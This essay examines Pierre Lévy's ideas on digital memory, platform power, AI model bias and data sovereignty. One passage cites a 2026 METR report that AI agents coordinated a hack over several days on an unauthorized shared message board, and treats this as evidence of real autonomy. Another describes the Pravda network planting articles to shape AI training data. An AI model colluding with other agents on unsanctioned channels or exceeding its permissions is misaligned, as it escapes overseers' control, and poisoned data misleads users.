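# Pierre Lévy on the Algorithmic Medium, Platform Power and the Governance of Digital Memory

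## The algorithmic medium as humanity's shared memory

Pierre Lévy is a French-language philosopher of digital culture who has worked for much of his career in Canada. His book *L'intelligence collective* (1994) appeared when fewer than 1% of people had an Internet connection, and forecast that the network would become the main medium of human communication. In later work he has argued that networked data and the algorithms that process them form a new medium, which now holds humanity's shared memory. He has also written about the power of the large companies that run this medium, the rules that should govern it, and IEML (Information Economy MetaLanguage), a constructed language he hopes to use to organise it.

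Lévy was a professor at the University of Ottawa in the 2010s and is now an associate researcher at the University of Montréal and head of the company INTLEKT Metadata. His other large work, *La sphère sémantique* (2011), sets out a research programme for making meaning computable. In *The Philosophical Concept of Algorithmic Intelligence*, Lévy (2014) recalls spending more than four hundred pages justifying the programme because nobody in the scientific community thought it could succeed.

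Collective intelligence, the idea that runs through all these books, is the capacity of a group to learn, remember, solve problems and create together. It becomes reflexive when the members can observe and examine how their group produces knowledge. Lévy compares this to a dancer who corrects a movement by watching it in a mirror. Individuals would gain more shared knowledge of the thinking they take part in, but the group itself, unlike the dancer, has no consciousness and, Lévy says, will not acquire one. In 2014 he judged that crowdsourcing, big data and mass higher education had raised humanity's cognitive power but had not made its collective intelligence reflexive.

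### Why "algorithmic"

Lévy (2017) argues in *La pyramide algorithmique* that the digital is a medium. His argument begins with the structure of a symbol. The word "tree" has a part that people can hear or see, which linguists call the signifier, and a part that they can only think, the concept of a tree, or the signified. People grasp concepts through signifiers, and media are the tools they use to record, store, display and transmit signifiers. The human body was the earliest medium, with its speech, dance and tattoos. Later media took over operations that the body had performed. The post carries messages, the printing press copies them and radio broadcasts them. Computers also work on signifiers but, unlike the older media, they transform them automatically.

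Lévy prefers "algorithmic medium" to "digital medium" because the automatic transformation of symbols sets this medium apart. An algorithm is a procedure that solves a whole class of problems in a finite time by working on coded data. Calculating machines existed before computers, but they did only arithmetic. The telegraph, the telephone and radio used electricity to transmit messages quickly, and the only exception he allows is the automatic telephone exchange.

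A printed newspaper is the same for everyone who buys it, but a search page or social feed is computed and may differ for two people who ask for it in the same minute. Lévy thinks most users have not yet noticed this and treat the Internet as a cheap publishing house and television station, much as the first printers imitated the look of manuscripts.

### Five stages and their addresses

Lévy divides the growth of the algorithmic medium into five stages, the last of which is hypothetical. The less familiar history of addresses underlies these stages.

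| Period | What spread | Share of humanity, as Lévy gives it | What gained an address |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955–1975 | Mainframes in large firms, laboratories and government offices | Under 1% | Cells in each computer's own memory |
| 1975–1995 | Personal computers and the Internet | A little over 1% | Computers |
| 1995–2015 | The Web, smartphones and social media | Rising to 50% | Data, through URLs |
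| From 2015 | Cloud computing with machine learning and blockchains | Almost everyone | Nothing new |
| Hypothetical | The "semantic sphere" | No figure | Concepts |

Programs find data by its address, so they can reach only as far as their addresses do. Lévy gives the example of a program that lists a firm's employees by birthday. Its instructions don't name any employee, but tell the machine to fetch whatever is stored at certain addresses in memory, pick out the dates of birth and write a calendar at other addresses. When addresses covered only a single machine, programs were confined to it. The Internet protocol gave every connected computer an address, which let machines divide work among themselves. Around 1995 the Web did the same for data. A program anywhere could use a URL to retrieve a document stored anywhere else, which in effect turned many separate databases into one virtual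 database. Each addressing system was built on top of the earlier ones, which stayed in place.

Lévy extends the series by one step, arguing that concepts could have universal addresses as computers and data do. His candidate for this addressing system is IEML, which was still a prototype in 2017. The extrapolation is weaker than it looks because it relies on only two earlier systems, and because cloud computing and machine learning, which belong to the stage that began in 2015, spread without any new kind of address. The case for addressing concepts therefore has to rest on what such addresses would do for people.

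His population figures also need correcting, because "almost everyone" was premature. By his own later numbers, 65% of the world had Internet access in 2023, and about six billion of 8.3 billion people, or some 72%, had it in 2026. In *Symbolism, Digital Culture and Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the education journal *RED*, Lévy (2025) revises other parts of the history. He now estimates that less than one person in a thousand had direct contact with the early mainframes, and he no longer includes blockchains in the sequence. In 2017 he had expected these ledgers, which many computers keep jointly and nobody can quietly alter, to take over the registering of contracts, property and votes from public and private offices. He now identifies the current period with artificial intelligence and the American and Chinese operators of large data centres.

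Digital memory has built up over these stages. It is the mass of networked data that people add to, search and act on, together with the links and rankings among the data. The word "memory" describes how people use it. Lévy writes that people remember by means of libraries and algorithms, but that a library does not itself remember, just as an algorithm does not think. His further claim that information found at one point of the network is available at every point is too strong. A URL gives a document's location, but a reader who follows it may still meet a password prompt, a fee or an error message.

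### Communication through traces

To explain how people communicate through this memory, Lévy borrows the concept of stigmergy from the study of insects. Stigmergy, from the Greek for "mark" and "work", is indirect communication through traces left in a shared environment. An ant that has found food, for example, lays a scent trail on its way home. Other ants follow the trail and add their own scent as they return. Lévy (2023) writes in *The Digital Public Sphere* that most social communication now works this way.

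Suppose a woman reads an article about flood defences, presses "like" and tags it "rivers". The platform stores both acts as data. The article's text stays the same, but the article is now linked to her account, has one more approval and is grouped with everything else that carries the tag. When a stranger searches for "rivers" or opens a feed, a ranking program uses those relations, and the article may appear slightly higher as a result. The platform also records whether the stranger reads it, shares it or scrolls past. An engineer may later use the same records to train a recommendation system or some other model, and the woman's two clicks will then have a tiny effect on what that model shows to people who have never seen the article. She need not have intended or known about any of this. Links work the same way. Google's original ranking method, PageRank, raised the sites that received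 the most links from other much-linked sites, so anyone who added a link for readers' convenience also slightly influenced what other people would find.

This is why Lévy objects to the usual description of the Internet. Textbooks distinguish one-to-one communication (a letter), one-to-many (a broadcast) and many-to-many (the Internet). The last label describes sending accurately but not receiving, because nobody can listen to everyone. People contribute to a common store and learn of its contents through automated search and selection. "Many-to-many" leaves out both the store and the selection, which are the places where anyone could exert control.

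The ants are a less exact model than Lévy suggests. An ant smells the trail itself, whereas a user sees what a ranking program has selected under rules set by its owner. Lévy somewhat played this down in 2017, arguing that users command the Facebook feed through their own likes and shares, that anyone who behaves differently for a few days will see it change, and that only people who act without reflection are caught in the "bubble" of like-minded content. Users' behaviour does affect the feed, but that does not mean they command it, because they have no say in which behaviour counts or how much.

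The concept of stigmergy is also broad. Lévy grants that any writing without a definite addressee is stigmergic, which includes most books ever printed. Online communication differs in its scale, and in that a trace can alter what others see without anyone having read it.

Some people now publish material intended for AI models rather than human readers. In *AI is at the Heart of the New Communication Ecosystem*, Lévy (2025) describes a closed circuit in which people produce data, the data train models, and the models help people produce more data. His example of its abuse is the Pravda network, more than 150 pro-Russian websites that publish about 3.6 million articles a year, nearly all produced and translated automatically. Few people visit the sites. On his account, the articles are there for AI developers to collect as training data for future models, and the main models do repeat their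 claims.

### Models as condensed memory

Lévy sees the training of models as a new step in the long history of people moving memory outside their bodies. Computers have always stored programs and data together, in the same code, but a conventional program isn't changed by the data it processes. In machine learning, data determine what the program becomes. As Lévy described the process in 2017, engineers choose a learning algorithm that simulates a network of neurons and give it tens of thousands of examples with the right answers attached. Training produces a program that nobody could have written directly. Because other examples would have produced a different program, he calls the training data the variable part of the program. He points out that living memory includes habits and ways of doing things as well as records, and machine memory had begun to resemble it in that respect.

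Lévy was unimpressed by the result. He wrote that the trained program "invents nothing" and described language systems as parrots with large mechanical brains. By 2023 he had changed his mind about whether such programs could invent. Neural models, he now wrote, compress the data of digital memory into patterns and patterns of patterns. Because they keep structures instead of copies, they can handle forms absent from that data and produce endless new ones. The later account is better because it explains how a model can write a paragraph that appears nowhere in its training data. It also explains a drawback. A condensed pattern does not carry the name of the document it came from, so a reader who wants to know who said something, and when, has to go back to the sources.

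### Is machine autonomy an illusion?

Lévy concluded in 2023 that models, because they condense what people have written, do nothing of their own. He wrote that technology can look autonomous, or about to become so, but that this is an "optical illusion" because human collective intelligence is behind every machine, along with the social relations that the machine embodies. An essay from around the end of 2025 lists the people involved, including those who build the data centres, write the software, sort the data and correct the answers, the millions whose texts are used for training, and the readers who find meaning in the output.

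*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, describes how agents built by OpenAI coordinated a hack over several days on an unauthorized shared message board.

Lévy is right that a machine's abilities come from people, who supplied the data, the hardware and the task. But METR's finding shows that agents with these human origins can settle on a joint course of action that no person chose or approved, and in that sense their autonomy is real. Lévy's reason cannot rule this out, because it would also rule out the autonomy of people. He himself insists that everyone inherits language, knowledge and tools from others, yet nobody concludes that a person who plans a burglary lacks autonomy. The finding is also hard to reconcile with his statement in *RED* that neural models have no understanding of time or causality,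 at least if understanding is judged by what a system can do. The message board was also a stigmergic medium by his own definition, so software can evidently coordinate through shared traces as people do.

The finding of coordination without permission does not affect his view of machine consciousness, since it is compatible with AI either having or lacking an inner life and a will of its own. In *A meditation on consciousness*, Lévy (2025) allows machines a form of abstract reflexivity but denies them felt experience and intentionality, the directedness of a mind towards something. The following May he still very much doubted that AI has an inner life or a will of its own, but proposed leaving the question open because nobody can test it by observation.

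His vocabulary has begun to shift, however. In *Reading the Present*, Lévy (2026) lists "autonomous software agents" among the things AI has made available to everyone. He published the essay one day before METR's report and did not explain how the phrase fits with the optical illusion.

### The longer history in the 2026 essays

The stages Lévy described in 2017 began in 1955. In two essays from 2026, he places the same developments in a much longer history and changes where the stages begin and end.

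In *Artificial Intelligence and the Human Condition*, Lévy (2026) distinguishes three regimes, manuscript, print and electronic symbols. He defines each by how people make sense of texts and of their lives, and in particular by what mediates between a person and something larger. When books were rare and costly, the mediator was a divine word or reason. As print multiplied books and readers, autonomous human reason gradually replaced this as the mediator, with Science, History and the Nation as guides to interpretation. In the electronic regime, AI mediates between a person and humanity itself, with its digital memory and connected infrastructure, which no individual could survey in a lifetime. Later regimes add to earlier ones without abolishing them. The *RED* essay of the year before counted five "symbolic operating systems" instead: oral culture, early writing, the alphabet with paper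 and the zero, print, and the digital. Lévy conceded there that any such division simplifies a continuous and uneven process.

*Reading the Present* gives a shorter, simpler account. Print set off a transformation that lasted five centuries, and about 125 years ago another began, which Lévy calls the electrification of symbols. It runs from the talking picture and FM radio through satellite television and the Web, and culminates in AI. He warns against explaining the period by media alone and also points to population growth, the move to cities, mass literacy and repeated world wars.

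In 2017 Lévy treated the computer as the decisive break, because radio only transmitted symbols while computers transformed them. In August 2026 he placed radio and the computer in one movement and dated the break to around 1900. He still listed automatic processing among the things electricity made possible, along with instant transmission and unlimited recording, but it no longer marked the start of an age. This somewhat weakens the case for the name "algorithmic medium". A historian could reasonably keep both boundaries, one for the speed of messages and one for their computation, though Lévy does not.

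Lévy's view of the future has also changed. In 2017, the top level of the pyramid was a semantic sphere in which every concept would have an address. In the 2026 essays, neither of which mentions IEML, the top level is conversation with AI. Lévy describes several layers between a person and collective memory. The first two are physical archives and the growing part of them that has been digitised. Next are the models, which he calls a "statistical reification" of the digitised part. The last layer is the shape a model takes for one user, through that user's documents, standing instructions and past conversations. He calls this individual version the "artificial person". It is singular but not autonomous, and the name does not give it the moral standing of a human being.

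He also gives it the role of a mirror, which he had once reserved for a science of meaning. With a record of their dialogues, people can retrace how their thinking developed, see where it went wrong and reinterpret it. But the mirror he described in 2014 was meant to show a group how it thinks, while this one shows a single user how their own thinking developed. Lévy does not explain how these separate, private mirrors would help a community examine itself.

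## The power of large platforms over the shared memory

The private mirror, like the search page and the feed, runs on a company's machines. Lévy calls the few companies that own the largest data centres and platforms the "data lords". They include Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft (which the French call GAFAM) and the Chinese companies Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi (BATX). He thinks their power has become political. His two main accounts of that power, from 2019 and 2023, differ on how far states can still control these companies.

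### Work that states used to do

In *Le rôle des humanités numériques dans le nouvel espace politique*, Lévy (2019) argues that the platforms now perform functions of sovereign states. Facebook claims to vouch for people's identities, and after a disaster or terrorist attack it tells families that their relatives are safe. Several governments display their land registries through Google Earth and Street View. Microsoft sells digital infrastructure to the public schools of whole regions and countries. Denmark has opened an embassy to Silicon Valley. In 2017 Mark Zuckerberg declared that one of Facebook's missions was to ensure fair and open democratic elections, a mission that would have been unthinkable when he founded the company in 2004.

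The policing of speech matters most to the argument. Governments and the public want platforms to throw out trolls and filter content, but also to guarantee free expression, so a platform always censors too much or too little. Churches and sovereign states used to police speech. Lévy says that when people demand that "King Mark" dispense justice across his virtual territory, they confirm him as its sovereign. He says they also prepare him to be a sacrificial victim, because people at the height of power attract attacks.

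These examples are not equally strong. A government that shows its land registry in Google Earth still decides who owns a field, and a ministry that buys Microsoft's software can, at some cost, buy another firm's. In such cases the company is a contractor. The regulation of speech is a stronger example, because the company writes the rules, judges the cases and enforces its decisions, usually without a court. But a public demand that a company enforce rules does not make it sovereign, just as banks do not become sovereign when legislatures require them to watch for money laundering. It matters more who prevails when the company and the state disagree. In 2019 Lévy thought that nation states had survived but no longer necessarily had the final say, and he placed the platforms above them, as a "political canopy".

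### The Platform State

Four years later he gave the states a larger part. *The Digital Public Sphere* defines a "Platform State" as what results when a political superpower becomes intertwined with a fraction of the digital oligarchy. The argument for its existence has four steps:

1. Political power is now largely played out in the digital public sphere.
2. The owners of the data centres have material control of that sphere and of the world's memory.
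3. They alone have the storage and computing power to train general AI models.
4. The contenders for world hegemony, mainly the Americans and the Chinese, therefore ally themselves with these owners or subjugate them.

Lévy gives a longer, open-ended list of state functions here. It includes money creation, market regulation, education and research, cyber-defence, propaganda, and surveillance of people and their bodies. He considers this "cloud bureaucracy" more efficient than the one nation states inherited from the age of print.

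The fourth step joins two different relations between governments and companies, subjection and alliance. If a government has subdued a company, the government makes the final decisions and the company is its instrument. In an alliance, each side needs the other, and either may sometimes prevail. A citizen who wants a post restored or a file deleted would have to appeal to different people in the two cases. Lévy had noticed some of this in 2019, when he called the American arrangement more ambivalent than the Chinese or Russian one, but the single term "Platform State" hides the difference. It implies that rulers and data lords have common interests without specifying which of them obeys the other.

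The third step was already too narrow when Lévy wrote it. He lists the owners as GAFAM, BATX, the big social media and a vague "and company". He does not name OpenAI, whose ChatGPT had recently made general models famous, or Anthropic. Neither company began as an owner of large data centres. OpenAI trained its early models on Microsoft's machines, and Anthropic has relied heavily on Amazon's and Google's. In late 2026 both are among the world's leading developers, so a company can evidently train a general model without owning a data centre if it can pay for enough time in one. This only partly refutes Lévy, because both companies have depended on data centres owned by companies he did name.

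Chinese developers have loosened the owners' control at another point. DeepSeek, which is missing from Lévy's list, and Alibaba, which is on it, publish the weights of capable models, the numbers fixed by training. Anyone with suitable hardware can download these weights, run the model and train it further, and the developer can neither take the copy back nor read the questions people ask it. Lévy observed in 2023 that specialising a general model costs little. But making one of the strongest models from scratch is still enormously expensive, and few companies can do it. The third step still holds in a weaker form, because a small group with access to vast computing power trains the leading models, while a much larger group can run and adapt some of them.

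### Four sources of a model's slant

Control of a model matters because, in Lévy's view, no model is neutral, although people talk about the "biases" of particular systems as if an unbiased one could exist. *The Digital Public Sphere* traces a model's orientation to four sources. The first is the engineers' choice of algorithms, meaning the kinds of statistical calculation and the structure of the neural network. The second is the training data, which favour the languages, cultures, philosophies and prejudices of the people who produced them. The third is human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and further training steers it towards the ones they prefer. This corrects the leanings in the data "by hand" or accentuates them. The fourth is the prompt, the user's instruction in ordinary language.

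Suppose a pupil asks a model who invented radio. English texts mostly credit Guglielmo Marconi, and many Russian texts credit Alexander Popov, so the mix of languages in the training data affects which name comes first. Generating text by favouring the most likely continuation will tend to strengthen the majority view. If the people who rate the model's answers prefer short, firm ones, the model may learn to drop the second name. A pupil who asks it to compare Marconi's and Popov's claims will probably hear about both, but would need to know of Popov already to ask.

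Lévy lists the four sources side by side, although they give very unequal power. The developer controls the first and the third and selects the data for the second, while the user has only the fourth. Downloadable weights change this balance somewhat, since the holder of a copy can add new data and feedback, but still starts from what the developer made. The list omits the standing instructions that developers commonly give a model before the user's prompt, and the material that outsiders can try to plant in the training data, as the Pravda network does. Lévy thinks regulation of these systems is undoubtedly necessary but will be difficult because they are so complex, varied and opaque.

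### Google as a judge of scholarship

Search engines raised the same worry before chatbots did. Lévy wrote in 2019 that an author or publication seeking recognition must reach the first page of results in Google or in Google Scholar, its search engine for academic literature. He has three objections to Google in this role. First, its aims are mainly commercial, which he does not consider an evil in itself, but science has other aims and other ways of settling disputes. Second, Google keeps its algorithms as trade secrets, whereas scholars are supposed to expose their methods to criticism. Third, almost everyone, including academics, goes to Google first, and it has no serious counterweight.

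Lévy does not blame Google alone. Universities also chase places in the Shanghai ranking, and journals advertise their impact factor, which divides the citations a journal receives by the number of articles it has published over two years. Research has grown into a worldwide industry whose managers favour numerical measures. Lévy does not object to calculation itself, but he does object to secret calculation from crude counts, which does not help researchers see how their own community confers authority. He proposes a set of open, adjustable "authority functions" instead. He thinks the effects go beyond careers, because schools, journalists and officials pass on what scholars produce, so a company that ranks scholars influences what everybody else believes. He asks whether people want to give the platforms the symbolic power that the Church once had and the university has now.

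The objection about secrecy is the most convincing of the three, because a scholar can answer a referee's reasons, but a ranking comes with none. Lévy goes too far, though, when he extends his argument from visibility to authority. His own description of science includes many other judges, such as referees, hiring committees, thesis examiners and funders, and a paper on the first page of results still has to satisfy them. Google's ranking also draws on citations, which are researchers' own judgements, and many universities pay for rival citation indexes such as Scopus and Web of Science. Google probably has most influence over what people read when they are new to a subject and have no other guide. That power is considerable, but Lévy doesn't measure it.

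### Did users put the platforms in power?

Lévy accepts much of the case made by the platforms' critics. In *Préface*, his foreword to a book on Facebook by the philosopher Gérard Wormser, Lévy (2018) asks whether the design of the service is "radically toxic". The company earns money from users' data, and users produce more data the more they depend on the service. He says that Facebook resells the data to advertisers. More precisely, it sells them the chance to use the data to target advertisements, but the incentive is the same. He also grants that political consultants such as Cambridge Analytica, a firm that worked for Donald Trump's campaign, exploited personal data, and that adolescents are especially at risk.

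Lévy disagrees with the platforms' critics about causes and responsibility. In 2019 he names several of them. Bernard Stiegler, a French philosopher of technology, had described Islamic State as a symptom of a social disease caused by GAFAM. Evgeny Morozov had led the American attack with a satire in 2013. Lévy calls Wormser's book very convincing. But he replies that blaming Facebook for Trump or Brexit is like explaining European fascism by radio, Kennedy's victory over Nixon by television, or the Iranian revolution by cassette recorders. In each case the medium helped some actors and distorted the existing balance of forces, but people, feelings and ideas also mattered. The comparison answers critics who name a single cause, but it does little to defend Facebook against those who say only that the company made matters worse, since Lévy admits as much about the older media.

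He then asks, half in jest, which side the common people are on. Academics, journalists and publishers curse Facebook, but "the masses", who had no voice in the old media, rushed into social media. Lévy suggests that the platforms were the industrial tools with which a generation achieved the greatest increase in connection in history, and that their users made them powerful. He traces the critics' reluctance to admit this to Theodor Adorno, the German philosopher who condemned the culture industries of the mid-twentieth century and even jazz. According to Lévy, Adorno's heirs, including Guy Debord, Jean Baudrillard and Paul Virilio, treat the public as uniformly passive. He says they deny it any autonomy in the present while promising complete emancipation in a future that never arrives.

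This is partly right. Nobody forced two billion people to open accounts, and a theory that ignores their reasons will explain the platforms' growth badly. But Lévy also holds that the platforms keep people through addiction. The two claims are in tension, because the more a service depends on compulsion, the less we can infer from heavy use about what users want. His foreword adds another difficulty. A network becomes more valuable as more people join, so someone who has come to dislike Facebook cannot leave without losing touch with those who stay. A person who joined freely in 2008 may have had no say in the changes since, and may have no comparable place to go. So users can be responsible for what they post and share without being responsible for the company's terms.

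### What the critics reply

Wormser (2018) makes a related point in *Facebook*, in a chapter he first published in 2010. Easy access to information, he argues, still leaves the great majority of people without recourse against decisions made in the places of power on which they depend. The flow of information also favours stereotypes and partial analyses that circulate in loops, and makes it hard to form an opinion firm enough for anyone to criticise. In *Les accrocs d'une stratégie mondiale*, Wormser (2018) adds that Facebook and its peers have shown neither the will nor the ability to steer their services towards exchanges that enrich relations between people. This is a fairly direct answer to Lévy's question about the common people, who have gained a voice but not a share in decisions.

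Bradley's *On the Collective Algorithmic Unconscious* (2022) sets Lévy against Stiegler and mostly takes Stiegler's side. Stiegler gave the name "noetic necromass" to the knowledge that past generations have left in libraries, schools and archives, which he compared to humus, the dead matter that feeds living plants. This is close to what Lévy means by shared memory. Lévy worries about who controls that memory, while Stiegler held that Amazon, Google and Netflix had seized control of access to it and were destroying it. He reasoned that people who leave their choices to automated systems stop learning how to do things, how to live and how to think, and so have less to pass on to their children.

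Bradley extends this into a reply to Lévy, who wrote optimistically that in cyberspace the collective unconscious becomes conscious and unites with itself. Bradley thinks the collective unconscious fragments and grows more impenetrable, and he points to addiction, loneliness and young people who withdraw from society altogether. He also finds in Lévy an "apparent paean to capitalism" and no criticism of the marketing industries that capture people's attention.

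Bradley's reply applies well to what Lévy wrote in 2000. Most of the passages Bradley attacks come from *World philosophie*, which Lévy published four years before Facebook existed, and by 2018 Lévy was describing addiction and the capture of attention in terms that Stiegler could have accepted. Bradley also argues more from Stiegler's theory than from measurements of what platforms do to people. Lévy has not answered one part of Stiegler's case, the claim about transmission. A society can store more than ever and still teach less of what it stores, and in his account of digital memory Lévy discusses storage, search and training but says little about whether anybody learns.

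### Can users burst the bubble?

The dispute about responsibility depends partly on whether users can burst the Facebook bubble by changing their behaviour, as Lévy claimed in 2017. If they can, people who stay in the bubble are to blame for staying in it.

He based this claim on everyday experience, not an experiment. Even if the feed responds to what users do, it may not change enough, or become varied enough, to free them from like-minded content. For example, it may replace one football club with another without affecting the user's politics. To test the claim, researchers would have to ask a random group of users to like and share differently, then compare their feeds and later beliefs with those of users who carry on as before. They would also need to change the ranking while users behaved as usual, to learn how much the company's choices matter compared with users' actions.

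By 2019, Lévy had shifted to describing users as shut inside the bubbles of a machine that returns only what they like, though he added in a note that these bubbles are less closed than the slogan suggests. He cited Elizabeth Dubois and Grant Blank, who argued in 2018 that people overstate the echo chamber, because political interest and varied media use moderate it. Their finding supports his conclusion better than it supports his mechanism. If people escape the bubble through newspapers, broadcasts or conversations elsewhere, a week of deliberate clicking on Facebook may do little for someone who has no other sources.

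### Ownership as the root of the problem

Christian Fuchs, a Marxist media theorist, traces the problem to who owns the platforms. In *Digital Democracy and the Digital Public Sphere*, Fuchs (2023) argues that capital, state power and ideology have "colonised" online public life. He adapts the word from Jürgen Habermas, who used it for the way money and bureaucracy take over areas of life that people would otherwise run by talking to each other. In his account, users produce material without pay and the company sells advertising around it, so the company wants as much material as possible and has little reason to care about its quality. Secrecy, surveillance and designs that keep people scrolling all follow from the need for profit. Adding more voices cannot solve this, because the owner still decides which ones people hear.

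Fuchs supports the argument with figures that vary in quality. Six Internet companies had a combined turnover of 857.5 billion dollars in 2019, about as much as the yearly output of 22 of the world's poorest countries. The comparison is loose because turnover counts everything a firm sells, while national output counts only the value added. He also lists the ten most viewed YouTube videos as of April 2021, led by a children's song, "Baby Shark Dance", with 8.3 billion views. He says that all ten are music videos, although his table classes one as children's entertainment. The list does show that a right to publish doesn't guarantee an audience. But "Baby Shark Dance" would presumably be popular with young children whoever owned the platform, and the list reveals little about where people get their political views.

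Wikipedia is better evidence for him. Like the platforms, it has a huge public and volunteer authors, but it belongs to a non-profit body, sells no advertising, and does not try to keep readers on the page with a stream of rewards. Fuchs counts it among the alternatives that already exist, but warns that such projects usually remain short of money. A change of owner is not enough by itself, since a government that owns or commands a platform can use it for censorship. Fuchs allows for this by naming state power as a coloniser alongside capital.

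His work also shows that Lévy's portrait of critical theory is out of date. In *Critical Perspectives on Digital Capitalism*, Allmer, Arslan and Fuchs (2024) introduce a collection of Marxist essays with examples of workers who are hardly passive masses, including protesters at an iPhone factory in Zhengzhou and the warehouse staff who founded the Amazon Labor Union. The same introduction summarises an essay by the political theorist Jodi Dean, who writes of "tech lords" and describes the precarious workers who depend on their platforms as serfs. Lévy's term "data lords" suggests the same feudal picture, but Dean uses it to explain how the lords make their money, increasingly from rents, services and licences. Lévy says much less about this, so he explains less about why the owners would resist reform.

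In the *Préface*, however, he doubts that competition law would work, because it would destroy companies that are "too big to fail", that every pension fund holds and that symbolise American power. This is too gloomy, as the successors of Standard Oil prospered after the American courts broke it up in 1911. He is equally doubtful about a public service online, because no government was championing one and attempts to build a "European Google" had failed badly. Fuchs proposes that public broadcasters start with national video platforms, using their archives and staff, and link them across borders later. He also helped to launch a manifesto for a public service Internet, which more than a thousand people have signed, including Habermas and Noam Chomsky.

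Old programmes might draw viewers to such a platform before their friends had joined, but those viewers might not stay. Lévy asks what advantage could persuade billions of people to move to small new networks when size is the main attraction of the old ones. The same question applies to the remedy he prefers, in which users would take possession of their data and choose among transparent algorithms.

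## Data sovereignty, commons and transparency

Lévy first presented that remedy as a plan for a public platform, in an essay from about 2017. The platform's core values would be openness, transparency and commonality, and its data and metadata would be "our common good". He added individual control over data in 2019, when he set out four imperatives that he thought well-informed people already accepted. In 2023, *The Digital Public Sphere* reworded these imperatives and added a fifth.

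| Principle | Imperatives of 2019 | Orientations of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge commons | Maximise them | Maximise them, following Wikimedia |
| Openness | Open data, models, algorithms and software | Open data sets and algorithms, as the free software movement does |
| Transparency | Optimise it for online processes | Describe AI training data and algorithms briefly, clearly and in natural language |
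| Data sovereignty | Individuals control data they produce or that concern them, as far as possible | Individuals and groups control the data they produce |
| Decentralised governance | Not listed | Govern online interactions through consensual procedures |

A knowledge commons lets anyone consult a dictionary, a court ruling or a research result without paying, and its openness lets volunteers improve it. Lévy wrote in 2019 that "open by default" was becoming the norm, citing Microsoft, which he said was moving all its software patents into open source. Microsoft had taken the much smaller step of joining a network whose members promise not to use their patents against Linux and related software. Lévy's forecast has held up poorly in AI so far. The strongest models of late 2026 are closed, and developers who publish a model's weights seldom publish the data they trained it on. Nobody can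 recall a downloaded copy of a model, yet Lévy doesn't discuss whether some models are too dangerous to open.

The 2023 wording on sovereignty adds groups, so a patients' association could have a say over its members' pooled data. But it drops data about a person that somebody else produced. Read literally, it leaves out a diploma issued by a university and a blood test carried out by a laboratory. Lévy probably did not intend this, because his own examples in 2019 included diplomas and health records.

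Lévy sets general directions but leaves open how to pursue them. He says so explicitly in the 2023 essay, and in the 2019 article he proposes no standard, protocol or platform and only advises readers to use IEML. This is reasonable in a manifesto, but most of the conflicts among his principles appear only when somebody has to choose how to carry them out.

### Proving a diploma

Lévy says that closed and opaque institutions from the age of paper have "confiscated" people's diplomas, health records, contracts and property titles. A nurse who trained in Lyon and wants a job in Brussels has to prove she has her diploma, but the university keeps the record. She has to ask for a certified copy, which the hospital may write to the university to check, and then send the same document to the professional register with a different form.

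He hoped that self-managed identity would put the citizen at the centre instead. The university would give the nurse a digital certificate, signed with a secret key that only the university holds. She would keep it on her phone and send it to the hospital, whose software would check the signature against a matching public key. This check would confirm that the university issued the certificate and that nobody had altered it since. The university would take no part in the check and would not need to know where she was applying.

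Lévy expected blockchains or other cryptographic tools to support the scheme. A blockchain can hold the public list of keys and cancelled certificates, but so can an ordinary government register. The EU's 2024 identity regulation gives member states until the end of 2026 to offer citizens a digital wallet for such certificates and does not require a blockchain.

The nurse manages her certificate but cannot award it to herself. Lévy accepts this, since he makes the scheme depend on a guarantee procedure that everyone recognises. Cryptography also can't stop the hospital from copying what she sends, or from demanding more than it needs when it has fifty other applicants. Only law can deal with that, so Lévy has a good reason to ask for legal as well as practical sovereignty.

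He also pointed to Solid, a project of Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the Web. With Solid, people keep their data in a "pod", online storage with a host they choose, and applications need permission to read or write there. The nurse could let a clinic add a vaccination to her health record, let the hospital read only that entry, and later withdraw both permissions. If she changed clinics, the record would stay in her pod.

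Solid is still maintained but not widely used. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, took over its stewardship in 2024, and the Web's main standards body set up a group that year to develop a standard from it. In Flanders, a public company called Athumi has used pods to let job seekers share verified diplomas with employment agencies. No large social network keeps its users' data in pods. Lévy had foreseen this difficulty in his essay about a public platform. He cited the relative failures of Diaspora and Mastodon, open counterparts of Facebook and Twitter, as evidence that good principles alone do not attract users.

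### Showing people their common pattern

Lévy wanted people to control their own files and also to see a changing picture of each of their communities, drawn from aggregated, anonymised data. In the nurse's case, a professional association might show its members which specialities are short of staff, where colleagues are moving and how long they stay. Employers and platforms can already compile such information, but the people it describes usually can't see it. Lévy's demand would give them access to it.

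However, somebody has to collect the data, and Lévy does not say who. Sovereignty also lets people withhold their data, so if nurses in badly run hospitals are afraid to share their records, conditions will look better than they are. Removing names may not protect people in small groups, because a table of midwives by village still identifies a village's only midwife. Statisticians can add random noise to the figures, but this makes the figures less accurate, especially for the small communities that Lévy wants to help.

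### Where the principles conflict

Openness conflicts with control when a company wants training data. A photographer who publishes pictures under an open licence adds to the commons, and a developer can then train an image model on them. The pictures are not fully open if the photographer can forbid this, but otherwise the photographer gives up sovereignty over them by publishing. Objecting later does little good, because a trained model retains patterns rather than files, and removing one person's influence may require expensive retraining.

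Lévy has not said which principle should give way. In the interview *Are social networks and AI responsible for our misfortunes?*, Lévy (2025) asks who owns the data about him and who produces it, but does not answer. He later calls data centres the new temples, where people sacrifice their data and receive the practical blessings of AI in return. This describes the current exchange well enough, but not how people could refuse it.

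Some data concern several people at once, as when a genetic test taken by the nurse also reveals information about her brother. Group sovereignty seems suited to such cases, but someone must speak for the group. If every relative has a veto, the brother can stop her from showing her own result to a doctor, and if the majority decides, the minority loses control. Lévy's "consensual procedures" of 2023 might settle this, but he describes none and says only that the movement behind blockchain indicates "a possible path". In blockchain, consensus means that the computers in a network agree, by a fixed rule, on which transactions took place, which doesn't show that people have agreed on a policy. When blockchain organisations hold votes, they often count tokens instead of people, so a few rich holders can outvote everyone else.

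Blockchains also make data hard to erase. In 2019 Lévy asked whether people could make Google remove results that slander them or reveal faults they had atoned for long ago. A ledger that nobody can alter would keep such information permanently, a problem Lévy does not discuss. Engineers can reduce it by storing the data elsewhere and putting only a digital fingerprint of the data on the ledger. Once the owner deletes the data, the fingerprint reveals little, though it may still show that a record existed.

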